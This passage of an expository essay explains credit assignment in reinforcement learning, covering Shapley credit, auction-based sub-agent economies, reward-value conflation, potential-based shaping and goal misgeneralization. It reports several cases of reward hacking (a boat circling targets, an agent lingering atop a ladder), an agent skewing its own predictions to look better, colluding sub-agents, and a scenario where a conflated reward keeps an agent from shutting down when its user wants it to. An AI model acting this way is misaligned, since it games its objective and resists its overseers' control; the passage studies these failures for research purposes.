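Researchers also use Shapley values to divide a model's output among its input features, and an observer could divide a learned value function's estimate the same way. When the agent holds the only key beside a chest worth 10, the Shapley value credits the key and the chest with 5 each. These credits describe how the estimate depends on its inputs, but 5 understates how much the key is worth guarding, since the agent would lose 10 without it.

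### Separating skill from luck

An agent's return also depends on chance, so a good credit method shouldn't give an action credit for good luck that followed it. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply the Shapley value to the actions in a single run and try to remove the effect of luck.

The method takes a recorded run, picks some of its steps at random, and replays the run in a simulator, replacing the actions at those steps with ones drawn from a *baseline policy*. As long as the replay is in the recorded state and takes the recorded action, it reuses the recorded chance events. The return of the original run minus the return of the replay measures what the replaced actions contributed. The method then divides this contribution among the actions with Shapley's formula.

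Reusing chance events cancels much of the noise. Li and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that adds 100 or nothing to the return, while the agent's action adds 1 or nothing. The toss makes the returns vary widely, but comparing the two actions with the same toss always gives a difference of 1. Their algorithm achieves this only in part, because it draws new chance events at any step where the state or action differs from the recording. It would reuse the toss if it came at a step before the changed action, but would toss again if both belonged to the same step.

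The credits add up to the return of the actual run minus the return of a replay with every action replaced. If the baseline is a fixed policy, its expected return is constant, so a policy that maximizes the total credit also maximizes the original reward. The incentive problem in the solo-work example doesn't arise here, because one agent takes all the actions and receives the total credit.

In training, however, Li and colleagues use the agent's own current policy as the baseline. The expected total is then zero for every policy, since on average a policy does as well as itself. The guarantee therefore applies only if the baseline stays fixed during each update.

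Li and colleagues also set out to prove that an action gets credit if and only if it affects the outcome. An action that never makes a difference does get zero, but an action that affects the outcome can also get zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 only if it turns the same way at two forks. Its policy always turns left and the baseline always turns right. Replacing either turn alone loses the reward, but replacing both keeps it. The credits must add up to the policy's reward minus the baseline's, which is 1 − 1 = 0, and each turn gets 0 although each was necessary.

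In their main test, the agent's first action chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets the reward. On the luck branch, the agent gets it half the time whatever it does later. Of the methods they compared, only theirs gave the first action more credit in a successful skill run than in a successful luck run. Only theirs and the ordinary advantage function gave zero credit to the last action on the luck branch.

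They then combined the credits with PPO and trained agents on a version of this task with 100 steps. Without added noise, several older methods did as well or better. When every reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method outperformed all of them.

The clearest results come from a task in which only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Across 1,000 runs, the new method always learned the right action. REINFORCE, a basic method that strengthens all the actions in a run in proportion to the return, succeeded about 58 percent of the time, and ordinary PPO about 5 percent. The new method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but replay doubled the simulation per episode, so it used about half as much simulation as PPO.

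A third task resembles the hunter's problem with up to 25 inputs. The agent must choose correctly at every position in a chain to earn the full reward, and at each position it can take a shortcut worth about half as much. Every training run began with one recorded success. All the older methods failed by length 15. The new method kept learning on longer chains, but only when combined with a replay system that returned to the steps with the most credit. Its performance fell on the longest chains because replacing actions at random almost always breaks the sequence. It used 16 replays per run here, so it needed fewer episodes but not less total simulation.

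Li and colleagues also computed credits for a small maze in which the agent takes 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. With random behavior as the baseline, all the steps received similar credit, because almost any mistake would have spoiled the run. With a baseline that walks toward the goal by the shortest path and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost nothing, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves the baseline would have got wrong shared the credit equally.

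Picking up the key earned no reward, but under both baselines it received about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later. The amount of credit still depended on what the agent would otherwise have done, much as the value of an input in Menger's theory depends on what its owner would do without it.

These test environments are small. The method removes much of the noise that hampers other learners, but it needs a simulator that can return to earlier states so the learner can try different actions.

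### Whether credit assignment needs a model

Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that this requirement is general. Demski defines credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements in strategy. A company with low profits can do this because it knows something about what causes them. It can separate weak sales from high costs, trace weak sales to a fault in the product, and ignore a recession that had nothing to do with its strategy. Without a model of these causes, the company couldn't tell from its profits what to change.

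Demski argues that even model-free learning, which doesn't predict what the environment will do next, relies on assumptions that serve the same purpose as those predictions. Researchers usually train such agents in simulators that they can run many times, and divide experience into episodes on the assumption that rewards in one episode don't depend on actions in another. An actor-critic agent also has a learned critic, which predicts future reward even if it predicts nothing else.

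This stems from a difference between learning to predict and learning to act. A forecaster who gave rain a 30 percent chance and then gets wet knows which way to correct the forecast. An agent that receives a reward of 5 doesn't know whether another action would have earned 2 or 50, so it can't judge from the reward alone whether to repeat the action. Demski calls this the *gradient gap*. The usual way to close it is to learn predictions first and then use them to judge actions. Demski presents this part of the argument as conjecture.

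One commenter objected that REINFORCE learns without a critic. Demski answered that the algorithm assumes episodes. The commenter then described a version without episodes, in which each reward strengthens all earlier actions, with more recent ones strengthened more. Some bad actions would get undeserved credit, but these errors should average out over time. Demski came to accept this as a plausible counterexample, but suspected that it still requires the agent to meet similar situations repeatedly.

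After that exchange, a weaker claim still holds, which is that an agent needs some source of comparisons, even if it has no explicit model, and that poor comparisons make learning slow. COMA gets its comparisons from a critic, and Li and colleagues get theirs from a simulator. GRPO has no critic, but it can restart the same prompt any number of times. In the task with 100 actions, REINFORCE had only its own noisy returns to compare, and it failed in about 40% of runs.

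Another commenter suggested crediting each part of a system according to how much worse the result would be without it. Demski pointed out that this also takes a model, because an agent acting in the world can't rerun the past with one part missing. Shapley's formula has the same limitation, since it can divide credit only when someone already knows what every group would have produced.

The discussion then reached Menger's problem with large units. A commenter observed that losing all of one's blood is fatal, but that doesn't mean more blood would help a healthy person. The proposed remedy was to turn each part's influence up or down slightly and see whether the result improves. The commenter pointed out that this is *gradient descent*, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments. It is also close to the economists' marginal product, and an advantage for training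 is that the credits don't need to add up to a particular total. The method shows which small change would help, but not what the system would lose if a part failed completely.

Demski also worried that if the part of an agent that chooses actions can influence the part that makes predictions, the agent could improve its apparent results by making its forecasts more favorable. Demski concluded that the predicting part needs protection, but found it unsatisfying that an agent should need two parts with different aims.

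In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes makes the case for protection by imagining a camper who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running toward him. If his whole brain learned to make this bad experience less likely, he might avoid camping there again. But he might also stop opening his eyes when he hears scuttling, or become worse at recognizing spiders. All three would reduce the bad signal, but only the first would help him. Byrnes therefore expects capable agents to train perception on accuracy and only some of their other parts on reward.

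Byrnes doesn't share Demski's unease about the two aims. A person can use a chess program without wanting it to care about world peace, and wouldn't want their eyesight to maximize pleasure. Similarly, an agent that understands why it needs accurate beliefs has a reason to leave the predicting part alone. Byrnes sees more danger earlier in training, when an agent may already be able to interfere with its other parts but doesn't yet have good reasons not to.

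## Learning systems that set values by internal trade

The parts of Byrnes's camper learn from different signals, and each part still needs feedback on how well it did. In one family of learning systems, trade provides this feedback. These systems consist of many small programs, or *sub-agents*, that buy and sell the right to act. The price a sub-agent will pay to act in a situation serves as the value of that situation.

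### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland developed the first well-known system of this kind, the *classifier system*. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes it as a set of many if-then rules that compete in auctions for the right to act and gain credit when they lead to good outcomes. Under the accounting method, called the *bucket brigade*, the rule that wins an auction pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it and keeps any reward that its own action earns.

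Suppose one rule fetches the key and another opens the chest for a reward of 10. Both start with nothing, and each bids half its wealth. The fetcher has no predecessor, so it pays its bid to the system. In the first episode, both bid 0 and the opener earns 10. In the second, the opener pays the fetcher its bid of 5 and earns another 10.

| After episode | Fetcher's wealth | Fetcher's next bid | Opener's wealth | Opener's next bid |
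|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 17.5 | 8.75 |

Both bids approach 10, at which point each rule pays out exactly what it takes in. This is the zero-profit condition from linear programming.

The bids also follow the temporal-difference update with a step size of 0.5 and no discounting, because a rule that bids half its wealth moves its bid halfway toward whatever it just received. With γ at 0.9, the same update earlier gave values of 0, 2.25 and 4.5 for the state before the key, which are nine tenths of the fetcher's bids here. The match is exact because neither bidding rule has a competitor. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) points out that Sutton's convergence proof for temporal-difference learning doesn't cover sub-agents that compete.

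### Property rights in the Hayek machine

In a classifier system, many rules can be active at once, and they usually share the reward. A useless rule that happens to be active whenever the chest opens would take 5 of the 10. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) calls this a tragedy of the commons, since a rule can profit from being active at the right moment even if its action does harm. The paper also notes that classifier systems rarely managed stable chains of more than a few rules.

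Eric Baum's answer was the *Hayek machine*, named after Friedrich Hayek, who had restated the imputation problem in 1926. It auctions the whole world to one sub-agent at a time. Only the owner can act and collect reward, and it then sells the world to the next winning bidder. A useless rule can no longer share in the chest's reward, because it would have to buy the world just before the chest opens, for close to 10, and then open the chest itself.

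Baum and Durdanovic state three conditions: everything is owned by some sub-agent, trades are voluntary, and whatever one sub-agent pays, another receives. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If the others refuse trades that lose them money, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total payment from the world. In Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, newcomers likewise enter the market only if they have greater expected utility than their direct competitors.

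The Hayek machine starts with a population of sub-agents made of random computer code. Wealthy sub-agents create mutated copies of themselves, and sub-agents that lose their initial capital disappear. The main test was to copy a stack of colored blocks using three other stacks, with a reward only for a finished copy. The best run solved almost 90 percent of 200-block problems, with hundreds of sub-agents acting in sequence. A neural network trained with temporal-difference learning never got past eight blocks, even on an easier version of the task. Both systems had a built-in function that counts correctly placed blocks. Without it, the Hayek machine managed about 50 blocks and the network four.

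Breaking the conditions ruined these results. When money entered from outside, the population learned to exploit that source and stopped cooperating on the problems. When taxes took too much money, the economy collapsed into essentially random sub-agents. In another set of runs, Baum and Durdanovic picked the winning bid at random, giving higher bids better odds, so an owner could lose the world to a lower bid. Those runs never solved more than six blocks.

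The machine also solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in the sliding-car game Rush Hour, though at most nine in any one run. For one puzzle, Baum and Durdanovic list the winning bids, from which each sub-agent's profit follows:

| Sub-agent | Paid for the position | Received for the next one | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
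| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 (the reward) | −0.74 |

Prices rise as the solution gets closer, although only the last position earns a reward. But these prices are rough. A1198 overpaid here but made money on other puzzles, and a competitor able to do A1006's job could have bid away much of its 4.53.

The machine solved about half of a Rubik's Cube and then stopped improving. The next useful sequence of moves was too long for mutation to find, and a step cannot acquire a price until some sub-agent can perform it.

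### Second-price auctions

Sub-agents in the Hayek machine pay what they bid, so they have a reason to bid less than a situation is worth to them. If opening the chest is worth 10 and the best rival bids 6, a bid of 6.01 yields a profit of 3.99, while an honest bid of 10 yields none.

Chang and colleagues instead use a *second-price*, or *Vickrey*, auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The opener now pays 6 whether it bids 7 or 10. Bidding below 10 can only make it miss a profitable purchase, and bidding above 10 can only make it buy at a loss. Bidding its true value is therefore best whatever the others bid.

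The winner's profit at each step is

reward + γ × (highest bid in the next state) − (second-highest bid in the present state)

The first two terms are what the step is worth to the winner, and they depend on what later sub-agents bid, which weakens the guarantee. Chang and colleagues prove that it is a *Nash equilibrium* for every sub-agent to bid the optimal action value of its own step, meaning that none can gain by changing its bid alone. The best step then wins every auction, so the system follows the optimal policy. If the task has a fixed maximum length, this is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

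The new auction creates money, a problem Baum would have recognized, because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. A buyer without close rivals can raise its bid without paying more, and so inflate the value of every earlier state. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble and prevent it by giving every sub-agent at least one clone. At the equilibrium in the theorem, clones make equal bids, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

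Other equilibria can be much worse. Suppose two sub-agents could earn 1 and 2 from a state, and they bid 100 and 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0, and keeps its 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither gains by changing its bid. If the winner has a clone that learns the same bid, the winner must pay 100 for something worth 1, and the bid can't last. But if the clone bids 0, the bad equilibrium remains. Discarding inferior strategies would eliminate it, since bidding 100 for something worth 1 is never better than bidding 1, but a learning algorithm won't necessarily discard them.

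In a one-step task with four actions worth 0.2 to 0.8, the cloned system's bids came closest to the true values. In a corridor of six states with a reward only at the end, none of the systems without clones found the best policy. When the buyer paid the second-highest bid and the seller received the highest, the sub-agent for stepping backward outbid the one for stepping forward. The fastest learner had clones, and the buyer paid and the seller received the second-highest bid.

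Chang and colleagues also trained a system to choose among three ready-made skills in a two-room maze, then moved the reward from a green goal to a blue one. The system adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills, and fewer of its weights changed. They propose that trade keeps credit local, so a change in one part of the system disturbs the other parts less, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

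### Prices without anyone adjusting a bid

Prices can approach values even if no sub-agent ever changes its bid. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a descendant of the Hayek machine built from language models. Each sub-agent has its own prompt, some wealth and a fixed bid, set slightly above its best rival's when it first competes. Sub-agents that bid too much go bankrupt, while those that bid too little make a profit and tend to be copied. The copy then bids higher and wins the auctions the original used to win.

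Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up at most one entry premium below the value of the best available sub-agent, and never above it. The result requires that the situation keeps recurring with stable payoffs and that, whenever the bid is too low, a nearly ideal newcomer has some chance of appearing.

On a set of mathematics problems, a population of restricted sub-agents averaged 43.9 percent after training. An unrestricted single model scored 51.9 percent, and only the population's best run, at 57.0, exceeded it. On financial research, the population averaged 52.5 percent, compared with 45.0 for the single model. Removing the auction that priced the sub-agents' work lowered the population's financial research average by 4.5 points, while removing the newcomers that correct the mistakes of failed sub-agents lowered it by 26.5.

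Fixed bids also slow the response to a change. Suppose an opener with a wealth of 50 bids 10, and someone empties the chest. The opener will still pay the fetcher 10 for the now-useless key on each of the next five trips, and then go bankrupt. Until then, its savings maintain the key's old value, as B's outdated estimate did for A in the earlier example of the empty chest.

### One owner or many

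In all these systems, the winner buys the entire state. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this a *deep market*, because a single good passes through a sequence of owners. They propose a *wide market*, in which the state is a collection of goods, such as iron ore and tools, and each sub-agent owns and transforms only some of them. A toolmaker could then bid for iron without estimating the value of the rest of the state, and many sub-agents could work at once.

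Selling goods separately brings back Wieser's problem, because what a sub-agent will pay for one good may depend on which others it gets. Suppose one sub-agent can earn 10 from the key and chest together but nothing from either alone, while another can earn 6 from either one and no more from both. The best plan gives both goods to the first sub-agent. Each good must be priced at 6 or more to keep the second sub-agent from buying it. The pair then costs at least 12, but the first sub-agent will pay at most 10, so no separate prices lead to the best plan.

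No other allocation works either. Unless the first sub-agent gets both goods, at least one good goes to an owner that gains nothing from it, so its price must be zero. The other good's price can be at most 6, so the first sub-agent would want to buy both. Unlike Wieser's three inputs, which had too many sets of prices that fit the best plan, these two goods have no such set.

Goods that come in small amounts cause less trouble, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that computing equilibrium prices is often intractable even in standard economic models. Raising the price of whatever is in short supply works when goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another. Keys and chests are not gross substitutes, because a buyer who gives up on the chest no longer wants the key. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some procedure finds the prices.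 They also leave open how to match what a sub-agent owns with what it can observe, and how to express standard reinforcement learning tasks in this form.

### Price recursion in a production network

Prices are much easier to find when the pattern of trade is fixed and small changes in inputs cause small changes in output. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that a producer who knows the prices of its outputs can price its inputs with the chain rule of calculus. An input is worth what one more unit of it adds to each output, multiplied by that output's price and added up across outputs. Repeating this step backward from consumers is the same calculation as *backpropagation*, which finds how each part of a neural network affects its final error.

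If producers also choose where to send their goods, the shadow prices follow a recursion like the Bellman equation. Suppose a mill turns each sack of wheat into 0.8 sacks of flour. It sends three quarters of the flour to a baker, for whom an extra sack is worth 10, and the rest to a biscuit maker, for whom it is worth 6. The average sack of flour is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, and a sack of wheat is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. In general,

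price here = utility gained here + yield × Σ (share sent to each buyer × price there)

The yield of 0.8 takes the place of γ, and the other terms have counterparts too:

| Production network | Markov decision process |
|---|---|
| One unit of a good at a producer | State |
| Sending it to a particular buyer | Action |
| Shares sent to the different buyers | Policy |
| Utility gained along the way | Reward |
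| Price at the destination | Action value |
| Average price over all destinations | State value |
| Price premium over that average | Advantage |

The baker's premium is +1 and the biscuit maker's is −3. Weighted by the shares, they average to zero, as advantages do. The mill should therefore send more flour to the baker.

The correspondence is exact when a single unit of one good moves through the network unchanged. When producers turn several goods into several others, a table of yields replaces the single number γ. An agent in an MDP should always take the action with the highest value, whereas a mill may do best to keep selling to both customers. Each extra loaf the baker makes is worth less, so the baker's price falls until it matches the other customer's and both premiums disappear.

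The derivation assumes that production and utility change smoothly, and that utility doesn't depend directly on how goods are routed. The derivation is simplest when goods never return to an earlier producer. If goods do return, they have to shrink on each trip around the loop, as discounted rewards do, or the prices grow without limit.

Assuming smoothness excludes the Austrians' hardest case. In Wieser's example, the value of an input depends on whether it is measured by losing one or gaining one, so there is no single slope for the chain rule to use.

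The recursion also takes the consumers' utility functions as given. One could explain a factory's earnings by what its customers want, and their wants by what evolution favored, but each explanation assumes another standard of value. Menger's chain ends at human wants in the same way, and a value function takes the reward function as given.

### Discovered prices and computed values

Hayek argued in 1945 that the central problem of an economy is to use knowledge scattered among many people, which no central authority could collect, and that prices make this possible. *Hayek and the Machines* (Caton, 2025) presents agent-based computation as a natural extension of Hayek's work and includes Baum's machine among its examples. The bucket brigade illustrates Hayek's idea on a very small scale. The fetcher doesn't need to know that the chest exists, because the opener's bid already reflects what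 matters about it.

When trade works, however, it produces the same values a single learner would compute. The bids in the bucket brigade follow the temporal-difference rule, and the honest bids in Chang and colleagues' theorem are optimal action values. Trade changes what each participant has to know and lets new specialists enter. A deep market gains only part of Hayek's advantage, since every bidder still has to value the state of the whole world.

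Sub-agents must also compete for prices to carry this information. Qi and colleagues point out that payments within a group of colluding sub-agents cancel out, so the group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders. The prices its members charge each other could then be almost anything.

The comparison with human markets remains an analogy. Israel Kirzner, a later Austrian economist, objected that Hayek's theory implicitly assumed an agent that merely maximizes, without specifying what it knows. Caton defends the computational approach as a model of behavior but warns against reducing human decisions to it. Entrepreneurs pursue several goals at once and may pass up a large profit for one of the others. Baum's sub-agents, by contrast, succeed or fail only by their wealth, under auction rules that a programmer chose.

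The cloned system divides a product exactly as Böhm-Bawerk's theory does. Every sub-agent has a free replacement, so its substitution value is zero, and at equilibrium it earns no profit. All the chest's value goes to whoever sells the starting state, much as what was left after seed and labor was credited to the peasant's land.

Without clones, the sub-agents are more like the hunter's rifle and cartridge. Under an auction rule that made them pay their own bids, single sub-agents in Chang and colleagues' corridor learned to bid close to zero. The one that took the last step therefore paid almost nothing for the earlier steps and kept nearly the whole reward, even though the earlier steps were just as necessary.

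## When a means is pursued for its own sake

Outside money ruined Baum and Durdanovic's artificial economy. Rewarding an agent for reaching a means can do similar damage, because the agent gets the reward whether or not it goes on to reach the end.

### A little value mixed into the reward

Marklund and colleagues call this error conflation. Let r be the true reward for being in each state, V\* the optimal value function, and r̂ the *proxy*, the reward that the agent learns to maximize. The proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if

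r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The definition also covers proxies that differ from this one only by a constant or a positive scale factor, since neither changes which policy is best.

Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, which gives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching an instrumental state, where every step gives a reward of −1. From there it can move to a terminal state, which gives a large reward, and then it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common or instrumental state indefinitely.

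Suppose the agent earns 20 in the terminal state and has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, which is 19/102 or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy scores the instrumental state at +1 instead of −1 and scores the other two states correctly.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
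|---|---|---|
| Go round the cycle | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

The proxy assigns 21/102 per step to the cycle and 1 per step to staying in the instrumental state. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there permanently. Its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

This proxy fits the definition of conflation. The example has no discounting, so a state's value here is how much more reward the agent collects in the long run by starting there rather than in the common state. This value is about 18.6 for the instrumental state and 19.8 for the terminal state. Mixing 90 percent reward with 10 percent value gives almost exactly the proxy in the table. Even 7 percent value would make the agent stay, because it stays whenever the proxy score for the instrumental state is above about 0.2.

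Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any degree of conflation, however small, leaves the agent with an average of −1 if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. For a proxy that is 1 percent value, their proof shows that a terminal reward above 90,000 and a chance below 1 in 300 are sufficient.

The example is so sensitive because the agent can't visit the rewarding state often and can stay as long as it likes in a valuable but unrewarding state. The same is true of the earlier example with a chest worth 10 and γ at 0.9, since opening the chest ends the run but the agent can hold the key forever. If a proxy adds 1.2 for every step that the agent begins with the key in hand, opening the chest at once earns 11.2, while waiting forever earns 12.

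Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example. They also expect their definition to be too strict for realistic cases, where anticipation of later reward may distort a proxy without making it an exact mixture.

### Learning rewards from choices

Designers sometimes reward means on purpose, to speed up learning. In a boat-racing game that Marklund and colleagues describe, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. Conflation of means and ends can also arise unintentionally when a program learns the reward function from people's choices.

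In a common version of this method, a person compares pairs of short clips of behavior, and a program fits a reward function on the assumption that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues therefore model a person as judging each clip by its total reward plus the value of its last state.

Suppose both clips last one step and start in the same state. The starting state contributes the same reward to both, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The program treats this as a difference in reward. A second theorem shows that conflation is complete with unlimited data, provided the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant.

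In the three-state example, a person compares a clip of the agent staying in the common state with one of it reaching the instrumental state, and prefers the second by 18.6. The program records 18.6 as the instrumental state's reward. Staying there now earns 18.6 per step by the proxy, while the cycle earns about 0.38. By a third theorem, the agent gets the worst possible average reward whenever the true terminal reward exceeds a threshold, here only about 1.01. The person's choices were sensible and their values were correct, so the error lies entirely in how the program interpreted them. With longer clips, which contain more actual reward, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

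Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned to play Atari games from learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also describe how conflation could keep an agent running when its user wants it to shut down. The user would value each step toward shutdown, so a conflated reward function would reward those steps. The agent could then get more reward by taking such steps indefinitely than by shutting down.

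*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior, can lead to a similar mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated to avoid the flu. A program that learns from her behavior may wrongly infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and so miss that she wants to avoid the flu.

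De Font-Reaulx proposes a model that records why someone values an outcome. In this model, an outcome's value is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose the vaccine lowers Miriam's risk of flu from 10 to 4 percent, and she values avoiding the flu at 50. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 to her, and it would be worth nothing if she were already immune. This is the same as Menger's loss rule if the 10 percent figure accounts for whatever else Miriam would do to protect herself. Such a model would reduce conflation, but Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and their example shows that even a small error can do harm.

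### Paying for progress

A designer can reward progress safely by paying for changes in estimated value instead of its level. Marklund and colleagues credit the classical method to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state a number Φ, its *potential*, which is usually a guess at its value. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus on top of the true reward:

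bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the bonus is the change in potential. Suitable potentials for the common, instrumental and terminal states are 0, 19 and 20, which are close to their true values. The agent then gains 19 for reaching the instrumental state and 1 for reaching the terminal state, and loses 20 when it drops back into the common state. These bonuses add up to zero, so the cycle still earns 19/102 per step. Staying in the instrumental state doesn't change the potential, so the agent gets no bonus and still loses 1 per step.

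With discounting, the bonuses over a whole run add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

where Φ₀ is the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ that of the next, and so on. Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains depends only on where the run starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if the potentials are badly wrong, although wrong potentials can slow learning. If runs come to an end, the designer must also give the final state a potential of zero. Otherwise an agent could gain by ending the run with a key in its hand.

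Shaping helps most when the potentials are the true values. In the chest example, those are 10 for holding the key and 9 for being one step away. The shaped rewards are then the advantages defined earlier. Fetching the key earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, while waiting beside it earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. Opening the chest earns 10 − 10 = 0, and waiting with the key in hand earns −1. The best action always earns 0 and any other action immediately earns a negative reward, so the agent can learn to fetch the key before it has ever opened the chest.

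If a learned reward only approximates these figures, its errors may not cancel around a cycle. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues (2024) trained agents on approximate advantages and got poor results in several environments. In an older case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received only half of the bonus. It was rewarded for getting closer to its goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to circle the goal without ever arriving. An equal penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward from circling.

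The same reasoning applies to *Unlocking the Critic*, which uses a frozen critic's estimate as a language model's only reward. A model that received this estimate at every step could increase its total reward by lingering in promising positions, but it would gain nothing by lingering if it received the estimate only once, at the end of an answer.

### Keys, coins and shields

Agents can also pursue a means for its own sake when the reward function is correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization if, in new conditions, the agent competently pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded.

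Langosco and colleagues trained their key-collecting agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The agent had little reason to avoid detours even in training. Its discount factor was 0.999, so a 50-step detour would reduce the value of a later chest by only about 5 percent. Langosco and colleagues suggest another reason for the result: an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so key collecting may be easier to learn.

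They also trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic and the actor separately. They showed the critic 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there. Instead, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right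 and the critic to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

An agent's value estimates may not show its goals, because the trained actor chooses actions without using the critic's estimates. CoinRun also differs from the maze in that the end wall was only where the coin happened to be, whereas keys actually open chests.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides a second example with a genuine means. An agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and colliding with a monster gives −1. A shield gives no reward, but if the agent holds one when it meets a monster, the collision destroys both. Shields are therefore worth collecting only while monsters remain.

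Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. The agents often destroyed every monster early on. After that, the 25-step agents kept collecting shields, and they ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

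### Training where means and end come apart

The longer episodes helped because they included situations where shields were useless. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. A designer who doesn't know which mistake an agent will make needs a way to find such situations automatically.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes *minimax-regret* training, in which a second program searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those levels. *Regret* is the best achievable return minus the agent's actual return. An agent that hoards keys has little regret in a maze full of chests and much more in a maze full of spare keys.

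One theorem covers ordinary training, and another covers minimax-regret training. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and 1 percent of training levels reveal the difference between the proxy goal and the true one. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can produce such an agent. Minimax-regret training that comes equally close to its own optimum leaves a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, because the program that searches for high-regret levels would otherwise have found a worse one. The agent therefore does nearly as well as possible however the mix of levels changes. The second theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in.

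In this version of keys and chests, most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training produced agents that hoarded keys until that share reached about 10 percent. The most flexible minimax-regret method, which also edits existing mazes to create new ones, avoided the problem at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But it measured regret with an algorithm that computed the best possible return for each maze.

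Designers rarely have such an algorithm. The same method did worse than ordinary training when it used the best return so far in each level as its estimate of the best possible return. An agent is unlikely to stumble on a high return in a maze with few chests, so the program underestimated how much the agent was losing there. Menger's loss rule also requires knowing the best possible outcome, since the size of a loss can't be determined without it.

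Minimax-regret training doesn't fix conflation. It relies on the reward being correct in the unusual levels it finds, and a reward function that rewarded collecting keys would make hoarding them look like the best policy in those levels too.

### A goal, a carried-over estimate or a habit

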